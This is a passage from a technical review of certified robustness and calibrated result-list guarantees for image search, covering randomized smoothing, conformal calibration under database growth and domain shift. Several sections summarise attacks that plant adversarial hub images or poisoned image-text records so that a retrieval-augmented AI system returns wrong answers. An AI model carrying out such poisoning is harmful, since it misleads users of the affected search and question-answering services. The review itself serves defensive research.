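The rank certificate's error term, √(ln(2|C|/β)/(2N)), grows only slightly with the number of candidates |C|. With a 1% error probability (β) and 100,000 noisy copies (N), it is 0.0078 for a thousand candidates and 0.0114 for a billion. Large errors in an average of many samples are so rare that a slightly wider margin lowers the bound on each estimate's error probability by a factor of a million. About 213,000 noisy copies would reduce the term for a billion candidates to 0.0078. A single near-duplicate in the wrong place can weaken the certificate far more than the larger error term does.

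RetrievalGuard's deduction of 0.068 doesn't depend on the size of the database. The proof justifies this for wrong candidates, because it uses the one whose true smoothed embedding is nearest to the query, and the noise doesn't affect which one that is. But for right candidates, Wu and colleagues pick the one that is nearest according to the noisy estimates, then apply an error bound that holds only for an image chosen in advance. Picking an image this way favours those whose distance was underestimated, so the stated error probability doesn't strictly follow.

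The gap is easy to fix by requiring the bound to hold for all correct candidates at once. This raises the deduction from 0.068 to 0.070 for five correct candidates and to 0.084 for a thousand. The number of incorrect candidates still does not affect the deduction.

### Certifying a live query

An operator can compute a certificate for a customer's photo against the current database. The rank certificate is easier to use because it needs no class labels. For certificates against query attacks, each new product needs only one ordinary run of the encoder before it can be included. With 100,000 noisy copies, the smoothed version would take about three minutes per query on the graphics card that Wu and colleagues used.

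RetrievalGuard is harder to apply to live searches. It has to average noisy copies of every new product. It also needs the query's class to compute the margin between right and wrong candidates, and a customer's photo comes without a label. The operator could treat the class of the first result as the right one, but the certificate would then show only that this class, which might be wrong, stays in first place.

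The photo submitted as a live query may already contain an attacker's changes. If it has a certificate for changes of up to 0.05 and the attacker's change was no larger, the original photo is also within the certified range and would have given the candidate the same rank, to within the stated tolerance.

Each of Sun and colleagues' certificates involves only one stored reference, so new database entries cannot invalidate it. The service can still become less useful as the database grows, because false matches become more likely. If each comparison with an unrelated image has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a database of a million entries produces at least one false match for 63% of unrelated queries.

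A published certified recall can go out of date even if the system issues certificates for live queries. As the database grows, the same test queries may lose or gain certificates, and new customers send pictures that were not in the test set. An operator can count how many live queries get a certificate, but cannot tell how many of the certified results are correct without labels. To update certified recall, the operator has to label new test queries and run them against the current database.

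### Images planted by attackers

The survival formula assumes that new images land at random, but an attacker can choose where an image lands. The certificates against small changes do not cover this attack, because they assume that nobody adds images to the database. A planted image can contain anything, and it ranks first if it lands closer to the query than the right candidate does.

Rank certificates do offer some protection because, by the formula, each planted image adds at most one to the worst-case rank, whatever it shows. If the armchair has eight spare places, it stays among the ten results despite any eight planted images, even if the attacker also alters the query within the certified size. A ninth image removes the guarantee, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how many images one person can upload.

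One added image can affect many searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied hubs, which are stored items that lie unusually close to many queries. They slightly altered ordinary images to move the image embeddings towards the centre of a sample of 100 queries. In a test that used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 COCO photographs, a single planted image came first for more than 21,000 captions, while the most frequent natural hub came first for 102.

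The encoder, ImageBind, placed captions closer on average to the planted image (similarity 0.392) than to their own photos (0.311). As a result, the share of correct matches in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. Recall among the first ten results barely changed, from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single planted image takes up only one place.

Searches that start from an image, which certificates for image retrieval cover, were more resistant to the attack than searches that start from text. Zhang and colleagues tested them on a database of 200 bird photos, one for each species. With the OpenCLIP-ViT encoder, the planted image came first for 4.1% of queries and was among the first ten for 90.7%. They suspect that image search is more resistant because images lie closer to other images than to texts, so a planted image has to outrank much stronger genuine matches. In a larger database with more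 of these matches, it would probably reach the first ten less often. They also tested an image search application from the database company Pinecone without knowing its exact encoder. The planted image came first for 7.5% of queries and was among the first five for 31.7%.

These experiments tested attacks on uncertified systems, so they are only indirect evidence about certificates. They also suggest that ordinary growth may invalidate certificates unevenly. In the bird test, some unaltered photos ranked first for as many as 100 of the 5,724 queries, although each photo matched only about 28. A new product that similarly ranks first for many queries could invalidate dozens of certificates at once, while most other additions invalidate none.

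A known remedy for natural hubs checks each stored image against a bank of typical queries and lowers its score if it appears too often in the results. It cut the planted image's share of first places in the caption searches from 85.1% to zero. But a hub aimed at one narrow group of related queries still came first for 95.3% of them. The remedy also takes a lot of computation in a growing database, because every addition requires a fresh calculation. If the operator recalculates only occasionally, a new hub can distort search results until the next update. Zhang and colleagues tested only the version that recalculates after every addition.

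A large database gives little protection against a targeted attack. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which answers questions about pictures after looking up relevant records in a database of 481,782 image-text records. For each question, Ju and colleagues planted three unrelated images. The system wrote the captions itself, and the method was designed to keep them accurate, so an inspector who compared image and caption might see nothing wrong. On average, the system then gave wrong answers to 77.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. In a second test, 75 planted images shared among 25 groups of questions caused 51.6% to fail. The attacker needs access to the search model's image encoder and to the captioning model. The system also retrieved only three records per question, so three planted images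 could displace all the genuine evidence.

### Certified defences against inserted data

Proofs of robustness to planted data exist, but they hold for a limited number of planted items rather than a limited size of change, and they assume that the query is unaltered. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that label an image by a vote among its k nearest stored examples. A planted example can add one vote for the runner-up and push out one vote for the leader, so it reduces the lead by at most two. With a single neighbour, one insertion can change the result. With 5,000 neighbours, of which 3,500 vote for the leading label and 1,000 for the next, up to 1,249 insertions cannot change it.

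This guarantee covers both honest and hostile additions, wherever they fall among the existing images. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in their tests on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Using more neighbours made certified accuracy fall more slowly as planted examples increased, but it lowered accuracy when there was no attack. With 500 poisoned examples on CIFAR10, certified accuracy was 43.0% higher with embeddings from the CLIP model than without them. The method suits databases with thousands of examples of each class, but a database of 50,000 photos may contain only five of the armchair a customer wants, too few to win a vote among thousands of neighbours.

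For RAG, the available proofs mostly cover the steps after the search. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, assume that the attacker can place a limited number of malicious passages anywhere in the results. Their system divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has a language model answer from each group and combines the answers in a way that limits any one group's influence. On the RealtimeQA question set, it answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. The main tests allow one malicious passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues note that the task makes sense only if useful passages outnumber malicious ones, but a search for a rare item may return only one useful result.

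*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the embeddings of retrieved texts and bounds how far planted texts can shift the combination. The method takes all small subsets of the results and finds the most compact cluster containing more than half of these subsets. The proof requires most subsets to be free of planted texts. With ten results and subsets of two, two planted texts leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, which is enough, but three leave only 21. When Tan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the retrieved texts on the MS MARCO dataset, the attack succeeded in 1% of cases and accuracy was 71%. The bound applies to the combined embedding, so it does not guarantee the answer or the ranking.

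*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) comes closer to protecting the search itself. RAGPart, one of its two defences, splits each document into fragments, embeds different combinations of them and searches once with each set of embeddings. It then returns the documents that appear most often across these searches. But the original robustness guarantee no longer holds when the system returns several documents. Returning only one restores the guarantee but makes the search much less useful.

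## Result lists calibrated on sample queries

The certificates described so far protect a single search against deliberate changes. A second family of guarantees limits how often ordinary searches fail. The returned list must contain at least one true match for all but a stated share of queries, such as 5%. To meet this limit, the operator calibrates the list length, choosing it using sample queries whose true matches are known. Published tests use fixed databases for both calibration and evaluation, so they provide direct evidence about calibrated lists but only indirect evidence about the effect of database growth.

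### Choosing the list length

In *Risk Controlled Image Retrieval* (2023, final version 2025), Cai, Lu and colleagues proposed what they believe is the first guarantee of this kind for image search. Their method returns longer lists for harder queries. It gives each query an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1. One way to get the score is to run the encoder several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the embedding varies. The list length is K = ⌈κu⌉, which is u times a scale κ shared by all queries, rounded up. With κ = 40, a clear photo with a score of 0.1 gets 4 results and a dark one with a score of 0.6 gets 24.

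Suppose the furniture shop calibrates κ on n = 1,000 sample queries and wants misses in at most α = 5% of searches. It accepts a probability of δ = 10% that an unlucky sample leads to a κ that exceeds this limit. For each κ, a program computes the result lists for all sample queries and the share of lists without a right product (the empirical risk). It then adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), a correction for sampling error that follows from Hoeffding's inequality and is 3.4 percentage points here. The program picks the smallest κ for which the sum is at most 5%, so at most 16 of the 1,000 sample queries may miss. A 5% limit requires at least 461 sample queries, because with fewer the correction alone exceeds 5%, and a 1% limit requires more than 11,500.

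Trying many values of κ usually requires a larger correction, because each value is another chance to pass by luck. That correction isn't needed here because a longer list never loses a match, so the true risk never increases as κ rises. The chosen κ can be too small only if the sample is misleading at the one value where the true risk equals α, which happens with probability at most δ.

The pseudocode of Cai and colleagues mistakenly goes back one step after finding the first κ that passes, so it returns a value that has not passed. With their step of 0.2, this shortens a list by at most one result.

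Cai and colleagues tested the method on photos of birds and cars, street views of Pittsburgh and chest X-rays. The observed share of misses stayed below every limit they tried. Systems that filtered results by uncertainty score without calibration exceeded the limit whenever it was below 40%. When the researchers replaced the score with a random number on the car photos, the share of misses still stayed below the limit, but the lists became longer. The guarantee therefore comes from the calibration, while a good score saves the user time by keeping the lists short.

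### An average over queries, without an attacker

The limit applies to the average over all queries, so one group of queries can miss much more often than the limit allows. If 90% of the shop's searches are for furniture and 10% are for jewellery, and 2% of the furniture searches and 32% of the jewellery searches miss, the overall share is exactly 5%. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) found this pattern in searches that combine a picture with text. Ordinary calibration met the limit on average but failed badly on the hardest groups of queries, while calibrating each group separately met the limit even in the worst group. Separate calibration needs enough sample queries in every group, and these are hard to collect for a product line the shop has just introduced.

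An attack that pushes the right armchair from 3rd to 500th place counts as a miss. If such attacks are rare, the average miss rate barely changes. If every query contained one, every search could fail without violating the guarantee. Adding attacked pictures to the sample would help only against attacks of the same kind and frequency.

### How growth breaks the calibration

The proof assumes that the sample and live queries come from the same distribution, and that the databases they search also share a distribution. Cai and colleagues call their method "agnostic to data distribution", meaning that it works for any distribution that doesn't change. Their tests satisfied this assumption automatically because they calibrated on a random half of the test images.

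Database growth violates it even when the customers and the kinds of products stay the same. Suppose a query's only match is in 8th place among 10,000 images, so seven wrong images are nearer. If the shop adds 90,000 wrong images of the same kind, about the same proportion, or 63 of them, will be nearer too. The match is then expected near 71st place, so a list of ten misses it. The uncertainty score doesn't lengthen the list, because it depends on the query and the encoder but not on the number of candidates.

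| Candidate images | Expected rank of the match | Expected to be in a list of ten | Expected results under a fixed distance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | yes | 10 |
| 20,000 | 15 | no | 19 |
| 50,000 | 36 | no | 46 |
| 100,000 | 71 | no | 91 |

We can estimate the overall increase in misses the same way. After the database grows tenfold, a list of ten contains the match for roughly those queries where it used to rank first or second. Suppose the match ranked first for 80% of the sample queries, in the first two for 86% and in the first ten for 95%. The share of misses would then rise from 5% to between 14% and 20%, even though the encoder and the difficulty of the queries have not changed.

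An operator can make this mistake without adding images, by calibrating on a random half of the catalogue and then searching all of it. The match in 8th place then moves to about 15th. But growth that also brings new correct matches may do no harm, because one of them may be nearer to the query than the old match.

A calibrated distance threshold handles database growth better than a calibrated list length. *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement* (2024) describes both. With a threshold, the system returns every candidate that is similar enough to the query, however many there are. Whether a correct match is returned depends only on its own similarity to the query, so new images cannot remove it. The limit on misses therefore still holds after any number of additions, provided that the encoder, the queries and their matches stay the same. But the list the user has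 to look through can grow with the database, and in face search each additional entry may be a false match to an innocent person.

The threshold loses this advantage if the limit applies to the share of all relevant items that a search misses, as in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2024). New irrelevant items still don't increase that share, but new relevant ones can. If the shop adds line drawings of the armchair and an encoder trained on photos places them far from the query, the search misses a larger share of the relevant images than before.

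### From film faces to surveillance cameras

In *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, Siddiqui and Rafi (July 2026) applied the procedure to face search. They used the same formulas for list length and sampling error, with a newer type of encoder and software that restores blurred faces before the search. They trained the encoder on IMFDB, a set of 34,512 pictures of 100 people from Indian films. On this dataset, the system met a 5% limit with lists averaging about 10 images, compared with about 30 for a ResNet50 encoder.

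They then tested on SCFace, a set of 4,160 pictures of 130 people that pairs mugshots with surveillance pictures taken from up to 4.2 metres away. The encoder had not been trained on these pictures. For the same 5% limit, the average list grew to 226 images with the newer encoder and 388 with ResNet50. Without face restoration, the average list was barely longer with the newer encoder, at 227 images, but rose to 409 with ResNet50.

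Lists this long would usually contain a match even if their pictures were chosen at random. If all 4,160 pictures were in the database and any other picture of the same person counted as a match, each query had about 31 matches. A random list of 388 pictures would then contain at least one match for about 95% of queries, and a random list of 226 would for about 82%.

Siddiqui and Rafi write that the system met its guarantees on both datasets. For SCFace, however, they show the share of misses only as curves, without numbers, and don't state which data they used to set κ. If they recalibrated on SCFace, the result shows that recalibration can work in a new domain, though with much longer lists. If they kept the κ from the film faces, the guarantee held in a new domain that its proof doesn't cover. Recalibration seems more likely. Since u is at most 1, an average list length of 226 requires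 a κ of about 226 or more, and with that κ the film faces would have needed an average score of about 0.04 to get lists of ten.

An old κ could easily fail on such pictures. With ResNet50, the uncertainty scores became much less accurate on SCFace and tended to be overconfident. Recalibrating raises κ to compensate for low scores, but keeping an old κ would make the lists too short. Siddiqui and Rafi leave adjusting κ automatically in unfamiliar conditions to future work. Their test also replaced the whole dataset instead of adding to it, so it is evidence about a domain gap, not database growth.

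### Two related guarantees from 2026

Comparing a query with every stored embedding takes too long in a very large database. Many systems therefore use a graph index, which links neighbouring embeddings so that a search can follow the links and examine only part of the database. This shortcut can miss near candidates. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (Li, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) calibrates such searches so that at least 95% of queries receive a required share, such as 99%, of the 100 nearest embeddings. The system uses a calibrated rule to decide whether the first quick result is good enough. If it isn't, the system searches further along the links, or compares the query with every stored embedding if the longer search failed its own calibration test.

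Li and colleagues use exact binomial probabilities instead of Hoeffding's inequality, which greatly reduces the number of sample queries. To show that the longer search fails at most 5% of the time, with a 2.5% probability of error, they need at least 72 queries, all without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality would require 738.

The tests used databases of 1, 5 and 10 million images with text queries, and one of 100 million image embeddings with image queries. With the calibrated system, the share of queries that met the target was at least 99.2% in the text searches and 97.5% in the largest database. Four methods without a formal guarantee did much worse when the target was 99% of the nearest embeddings. Their share fell from 60–62% with 1 million images to 40–42% with 10 million. However, the calibrated system slowed down more over the same range, becoming about four times slower, compared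 with about 1.7 times for the other four.

In these tests, Li and colleagues compared databases of different sizes but calibrated separately for each one. They state that the guarantee applies with the index "held fixed", so the results don't show how an old calibration performs after additions. The guarantee also concerns the nearest embeddings, whether or not they are the right matches. For example, even a perfect index returns the right armchair in 71st place if the encoder ranks it there.

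Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-SAI*, limit a different error in product search. Their system reads attributes such as colour and pattern from product photos and writes them into the search index. No more than 5% of these entries may be wrong or lack support in the photo. In the test, 39 of 1,652 entries (2.4%) were wrong or unsupported. When the researchers chose the threshold without correcting for sampling error, the share rose to 5.8%, over the limit, even though the calibration and test products came from the same collection. The collection didn't grow, however, and they leave calibration across different catalogues to future work.

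### Repairs and their conditions

Calibrated lists belong to a wider field called conformal prediction, which has several methods for dealing with change. One of them, weighted conformal prediction, handles a change in the mix of queries. Suppose dark phone pictures made up 10% of the shop's sample but now make up 40% of live queries. The program gives each dark picture in the sample a weight of 4 and every other picture a weight of two thirds. If 12% of the dark pictures and 2% of the others miss, the estimated share of misses rises from 3% to 6%, and the program can lengthen the lists accordingly. *Show, Don't Ask* (2026) uses such weights to keep the guarantee valid throughout a search in which the user chooses among example pictures over several turns.

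The operator has to know the weights, and every kind of live query must have had a chance of appearing in the sample. If the sample contains no searches for rings, for example, no weight can make up for their absence. Weighting the queries doesn't correct for a changed database either, because the program counted the misses in the old one. In principle, the program could weight the ranks of the matches instead, but the operator would need to know the ranks in the new database to find those weights.

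Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, can respond to changes in the database as well as in the queries. It lengthens the list after each miss and shortens it slightly after each success. For a 5% limit, a miss might add 1.9 to the length and a success subtract 0.1, so the length settles where one search in 20 misses. The method needs no assumption about why misses have become more common, but it does need them to be reported. A shop may be able to ask customers whether they found their product, but the police may never find out that a suspect was in the database but missing from the list.

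The guarantee also holds only on average over time. In the example of tenfold growth, the list has to grow from 10 to about 91 results to restore the old share of misses. Even if 20% of searches miss at first, the list grows by only 0.3 results per search on average, and more slowly as misses decline. The shop would need well over 270 searches with known outcomes to catch up, and until then its share of misses would exceed its limit.

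An operator may want to collect more sample queries over time and recalibrate after each batch. The 10% error probability in the method of Cai and colleagues applies to a sample of one fixed size, so every recalibration brings a new risk of error. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove that with corrections of this kind, the true share of misses will almost certainly exceed the limit again and again if the updates continue forever. Their own correction shrinks slightly more slowly as the sample grows, which keeps the share within the limit at all sample sizes at once, with a stated probability such as 90%.

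This doesn't have to mean longer lists. With 1,000 sample queries, a 5% limit and a 10% error probability, their formula gives a correction of 2.4 percentage points and allows 26 misses in the sample, compared with 3.4 points and 16 misses for Hoeffding's inequality. The correction is smaller because it accounts for the number of misses varying less when misses are rare. With fewer than 111 sample queries, however, no useful list can pass, so the system would have to return everything.

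In this method, the sample of queries grows, but the distribution behind it, and therefore the database, has to stay the same. Hultberg and colleagues also provide a version for changed queries, but it requires known weights, and they leave open what effect wrong weights would have. They tested their method on simulated data and image classification, not on retrieval.

Pooling sample queries collected while the database grows can misstate the current miss rate. Suppose 2% of 1,000 older queries missed in the old database and 8% of 1,000 recent ones missed in the current database. The pooled rate is 5%, but live searches miss 8% of the time. Rerunning the older queries on the current database removes this error, as long as customers still search for the same kinds of things. Staff also have to check whether any new products are right answers to the older queries. Otherwise, the program would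 count some successful searches as misses and make the result lists longer than necessary.

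## Experiments with a measured domain gap

Images of a new kind can affect a certificate by changing the distances between embeddings, but the formulas don't show by how much. Experiments can help if they measure the gap between an encoder's training images and its test images and then widen it in steps. The published experiments cover three of four possible combinations:

| | Classification | Retrieval |
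|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Many benchmarks | Graded tests on birds, cars and products |
| Certified robustness | Tests on corrupted images and in unfamiliar domains | No test found |

All the evidence in this section is therefore indirect. In addition, none of these experiments lets a database grow.

### Retrieval accuracy as the gap widens

Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, used the three photo datasets that also appear in the tests of certified retrieval: CUB200, CARS196 and Online Products. They measured the gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program runs both sets of images through a fixed network and compares the mean μ of the embeddings and their covariance Σ, which describes how they spread around the mean:

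FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means, and the second is zero if both sets have the same spread. Two identical sets have an FID of 0.

To widen the gap, Milbich and colleagues swapped whole classes between the training and test halves of each dataset. In each round, they picked training classes that lay far from the average training image and close to the average test image, and swapped them for test classes with the opposite property. If a furniture dataset started with chairs and lamps in both halves, enough rounds would put nearly all the chairs in one half and nearly all the lamps in the other. When swaps no longer raised the FID, they removed the classes that most resembled the other half, keeping at least 50% of the images.

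They trained encoders with eight methods on each split. The table gives the range across methods for the easiest and the hardest split. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how high all the correct matches rank, not only the first.

| Dataset | FID | Recall@1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 19 → 174 | 76–79% → 58–63% | 44–47 → 25–29 |
| Cars | 9 → 123 | 82–88% → 63–73% | 34–37 → 15–21 |
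| Online Products | 3 → 235 | 79–80% → 68–70% | 47–48 → 35–37 |

Recall@1 fell at almost every step. Mean average precision fell by a larger proportion, about half for cars, which means many correct matches moved down the ranking even when one of them stayed first. Neither score measures the margin. A correct match can stay first with a much smaller margin, so certified recall could fall faster than Recall@1.

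The standard split of each dataset is one of the splits in the series. It is the easiest split for cars (FID 8.6) and products (3.4), and the third easiest of nine for birds (52.6). Dividing the car photos at random, with the same classes on both sides, gives an FID of 2.3. Wu and colleagues used the standard bird and car splits for RetrievalGuard, so their certified results for cars come from a test with hardly any domain gap.

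Other things change between splits besides the gap. The exchanges gather similar classes in the test half, which probably makes the wrong candidates harder to tell from the right ones. Removing classes leaves fewer training images, which hurts recall, but also fewer competing candidates, which helps it. We can't tell from the table how much each effect contributed.

The test also differs from the case of a shop adding a product line, because all the test's candidates come from the unfamiliar half. It is like searching for a ring among rings with an encoder trained on furniture, so it provides little evidence about whether adding rings would affect existing searches for armchairs.

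On Online Products, ArcFace and ProxyAnchor, two methods that compare images with learned class representatives, did about as well as the other methods on the standard split but worse on the hard ones. The average distances within and between classes did not reliably predict recall across the splits. An operator choosing an encoder therefore can't rely on how well it separates classes on average to judge how well searches for a new product line will work.

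### Whether general-purpose encoders narrow the gap

An encoder trained on hundreds of millions of varied images may have had both rings and armchairs in its training data. Milbich and colleagues compared several general-purpose encoders, without further training, with encoders trained on each dataset. BiT, trained on 14 million labelled images, beat the specialised encoders on birds but did much worse on cars and products. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, came close to the specialised encoders on cars once the gap was large enough, but no general-purpose encoder came close on products. Using a larger network of the same type didn't help much either, since recall fell about as steeply with ResNet101 as with the much smaller ResNet18.

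The specialised encoders lost their advantage when the change was as large as that from furniture to jewellery. Milbich and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as birds and then cars. The specialised encoder beat an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet in only a few cases. The FID for these pairs ranged only from 349 to 386, although some of the datasets have much less in common than others, and the researchers suspect the measure had reached its limit.

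Fine-tuning the last layer of one encoder on five labelled photos per new class raised Recall@1 on the hardest bird split from about 52% to 61%. On the easiest split, where there was less to gain, it added only a few points. But fine-tuning produces a new encoder, so new certificates have to be computed.

These comparisons date from 2021, and newer encoders may do better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports a more recent but less precise test, a visual comparison on COCO photographs. For unaltered queries, an adversarially trained CLIP encoder found neighbours about as good as those from DreamSim, a learned measure of image similarity. For attacked queries, the CLIP encoder still found images with the same content, while DreamSim did not. The paper doesn't measure the domain gap, which would be difficult for any encoder of this kind because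 it would require comparing the shop's photos with hundreds of millions of training images.

Some evidence also comes from classification. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested whether each model's confidence matched how often it was right, before and after real changes such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. In both cases, the match was better for models fine-tuned from general-purpose ones than for models trained from scratch. This is encouraging for calibrated result lists, whose length depends on an uncertainty score, but it doesn't show that general-purpose encoders keep right and wrong products farther apart, which a certificate needs.

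### Certified classification on corrupted images

Only classification studies have measured certificates before and after a change in the images. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on noisy images and certified them by randomized smoothing. They then repeated the certification on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five levels of severity. They sorted the damage by the scale of the pattern it adds. Grain and compression artefacts change fine detail (high frequencies), while fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast alter broad areas (low frequencies).

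Their score is the average certified radius, with wrong answers counted as zero.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25) | ImageNet (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Fine damage | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Medium damage, such as blur | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Broad damage, such as fog | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| All damage | 0.363 | 0.256 |

On average, damage reduced the score by 21% on the small CIFAR-10 images and by 57% on ImageNet photographs, where broad damage reduced it by 74%. The certificates still hold for the damaged images, but there are fewer correct ones, or they cover smaller changes.

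The noise used in training is a likely explanation. It is equally strong at all frequencies, while a natural photograph's content is mostly at low ones. Relative to the picture, the noise therefore mainly disturbs fine detail, so the network learns to ignore grain but not fog. The foggy pictures were still recognisable, since networks trained to withstand attacks, but without certificates, remained accurate on them. Sun, Mehra and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers certified with interval bounds.

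FourierMix, a proposed remedy, varies the training images at all frequencies and rewards the network for giving the same answer to every variant of an image. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, it raised the average radius from 0.363 to 0.460. On damaged ImageNet images, the best version of FourierMix reached 0.399, but simply rewarding consistent answers to different noisy copies had already reached 0.395, so nearly all of the ImageNet gain came from rewarding consistency. Even with the best version, damage almost halved the average radius, from 0.751 to 0.399.

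This score can fall because more answers are wrong or because the right answers have smaller radii. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) also reports certified accuracy at radius zero, which is the share of images with a right answer and a certificate of any size. Dividing the average radius by this share gives the average radius for those images, which helps separate the two causes. The table shows the results for the mildest and most severe damage to CIFAR-10 images.

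| Training method | Certified accuracy | Average radius, wrong answers as zero | Average radius among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 68.6% → 59.6% | 0.392 → 0.298 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| With attacked images (SmoothAdv) | 68.1% → 58.6% | 0.490 → 0.404 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| With a reward for larger radii (MACER) | 73.5% → 63.5% | 0.457 → 0.364 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
| With a reward for consistent answers | 69.5% → 62.0% | 0.488 → 0.402 | 0.70 → 0.65 |

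For all four methods, the number of correct answers fell by a larger proportion than their average radius did. The last column probably understates how much individual certificates shrank, since images with small radii are the most likely to drop out of the average. The table also uses mildly damaged images as its baseline, so the loss compared with undamaged images is larger.

Certified retrieval uses the same kind of noise, and its tests on larger photographs used encoders trained on noisy images, so it may share the weakness. If it does, dark phone pictures would threaten a shop's certified recall more than grainy ones. But a search compares two images instead of assigning one to a fixed set of classes. If the query and the stored photo are both dark, their embeddings may move in the same direction and stay close together. Artificial damage also leaves the right answer unchanged, unlike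 the arrival of a new product. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that results for artificial damage don't always hold for real changes.

### Certificates in unfamiliar domains

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports more encouraging results for classifiers trained and certified by randomized smoothing on some domains and then tested on a domain missing from the training data. The classifiers still had some certified robustness on the new domain, and a stronger network, ViT-Base, had higher certified accuracy on both the training domains and the new one. This is consistent with Sun, Mehra and colleagues, who also found that part of the certified robustness remained.

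Surprisingly, certified accuracy carried over best to photographs, even though they were the farthest of the tested domains from the training images, with an FID of 34.3. Overall, visual similarity did not correlate with how well robustness carried over. One possible reason is that ordinary photographs are easy to classify, which FID does not capture because it only measures how different two sets of images are.

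In the retrieval tests of Milbich and colleagues, by contrast, recall fell as the FID rose across splits of the same dataset. Between datasets the link was weak there too, since Online Products had the widest range of FID but the smallest fall in recall. FID is therefore useful for building a series of tests from one collection, but a shop can't use the FID of its new jewellery photos to predict how much certified recall it will lose.

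### A proof about accuracy itself

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, instead certify that average accuracy stays above a stated level when the whole collection of test images changes by a limited amount. They measure the change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average difference between paired images over all ways of pairing the original images with the changed ones. If half of the images change by 2 and the rest stay the same, the distance is at most 1.

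The method alters each picture at random once before classifying it. For colour changes, it multiplies the red, green and blue values by random powers of two and rescales the picture so that its brightest value is 1. If the exponents have standard deviation σ, a Wasserstein distance of ε can lower the accuracy of the randomized classifier by at most

erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

RetrievalGuard's limit on how far an embedding can move contains the same expression, because both proofs depend on how much two overlapping noise distributions differ. The curve flattens as ε grows, so a given average change does the most harm when every picture changes equally. The proof can therefore use the average, even if some pictures change a great deal.

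Suppose the new pictures have twice as much red and half as much green, relative to blue. As powers of two, these changes have exponents 1, −1 and 0, so the size of the overall change is √2, or about 1.41. Accuracy can then fall by at most 5.6 percentage points with σ = 10, a value that Kumar and colleagues used, and by at most 52 points with σ = 1.

They also cancelled colour shifts by keeping one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaling it to a maximum of 1 and setting the other two to zero. This works because a colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, and random hue rotations gave 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. Computing such a certificate took about 25 seconds. The classifier then needs only one run per picture, whereas a certificate for a single search takes about 100,000 runs.

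The proof works for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on a picture and its label, so it should also apply to Recall@1 if only the queries change. If a shop recoloured its queries at random with σ = 10 and measured a Recall@1 of 72%, an average colour shift of 1.41 could not reduce this below 66.4%, apart from sampling error. But such strong recolouring would make it hard to tell a green armchair from a brown one. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it wouldn't show which searches are safe.

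A stream of new products has no such bound. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two pictures to infinity if their labels differ or if no permitted change turns one into the other. An armchair and a ring, for example, are infinitely far apart because no colour shift turns one into the other. If even one query in a thousand asks for a product with a new label, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the bound allows accuracy to fall to zero.

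Measuring the difference between pixel values instead gives a finite but very large distance between two photos with the same label. If the colour values of two 224 by 224 pixel photos typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range, the photos are about 97 apart. With σ = 1, a shift of that size again makes the bound useless.

Adding images to the database causes a further problem for retrieval. The proof bounds the effect of a change in the query images, but new candidates change how the system scores the same queries. A newly added image of a similar armchair can rank above the correct one even when the queries are unchanged and the Wasserstein distance is zero.

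### Benchmarks that simulate attacks and shifts

Large benchmarks cover many more models and kinds of change, but their results are empirical and don't guarantee robustness to other attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard test for image classifiers using AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. It also examined how the attack-resistant models performed when the images changed. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models under attacks and on datasets with unfamiliar images. For a given type of network, it found a trade-off between resistance to attacks and accuracy under natural changes. Adversarial training improved resistance to attacks, while pre-training on more data improved accuracy under natural changes.

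This trade-off could matter for a shop that needs both kinds of robustness, because an encoder chosen for its resistance to attacks may handle a new product line less well. But even good scores on attacked familiar images and on unattacked unfamiliar images don't show how well an encoder handles attacks on unfamiliar images.
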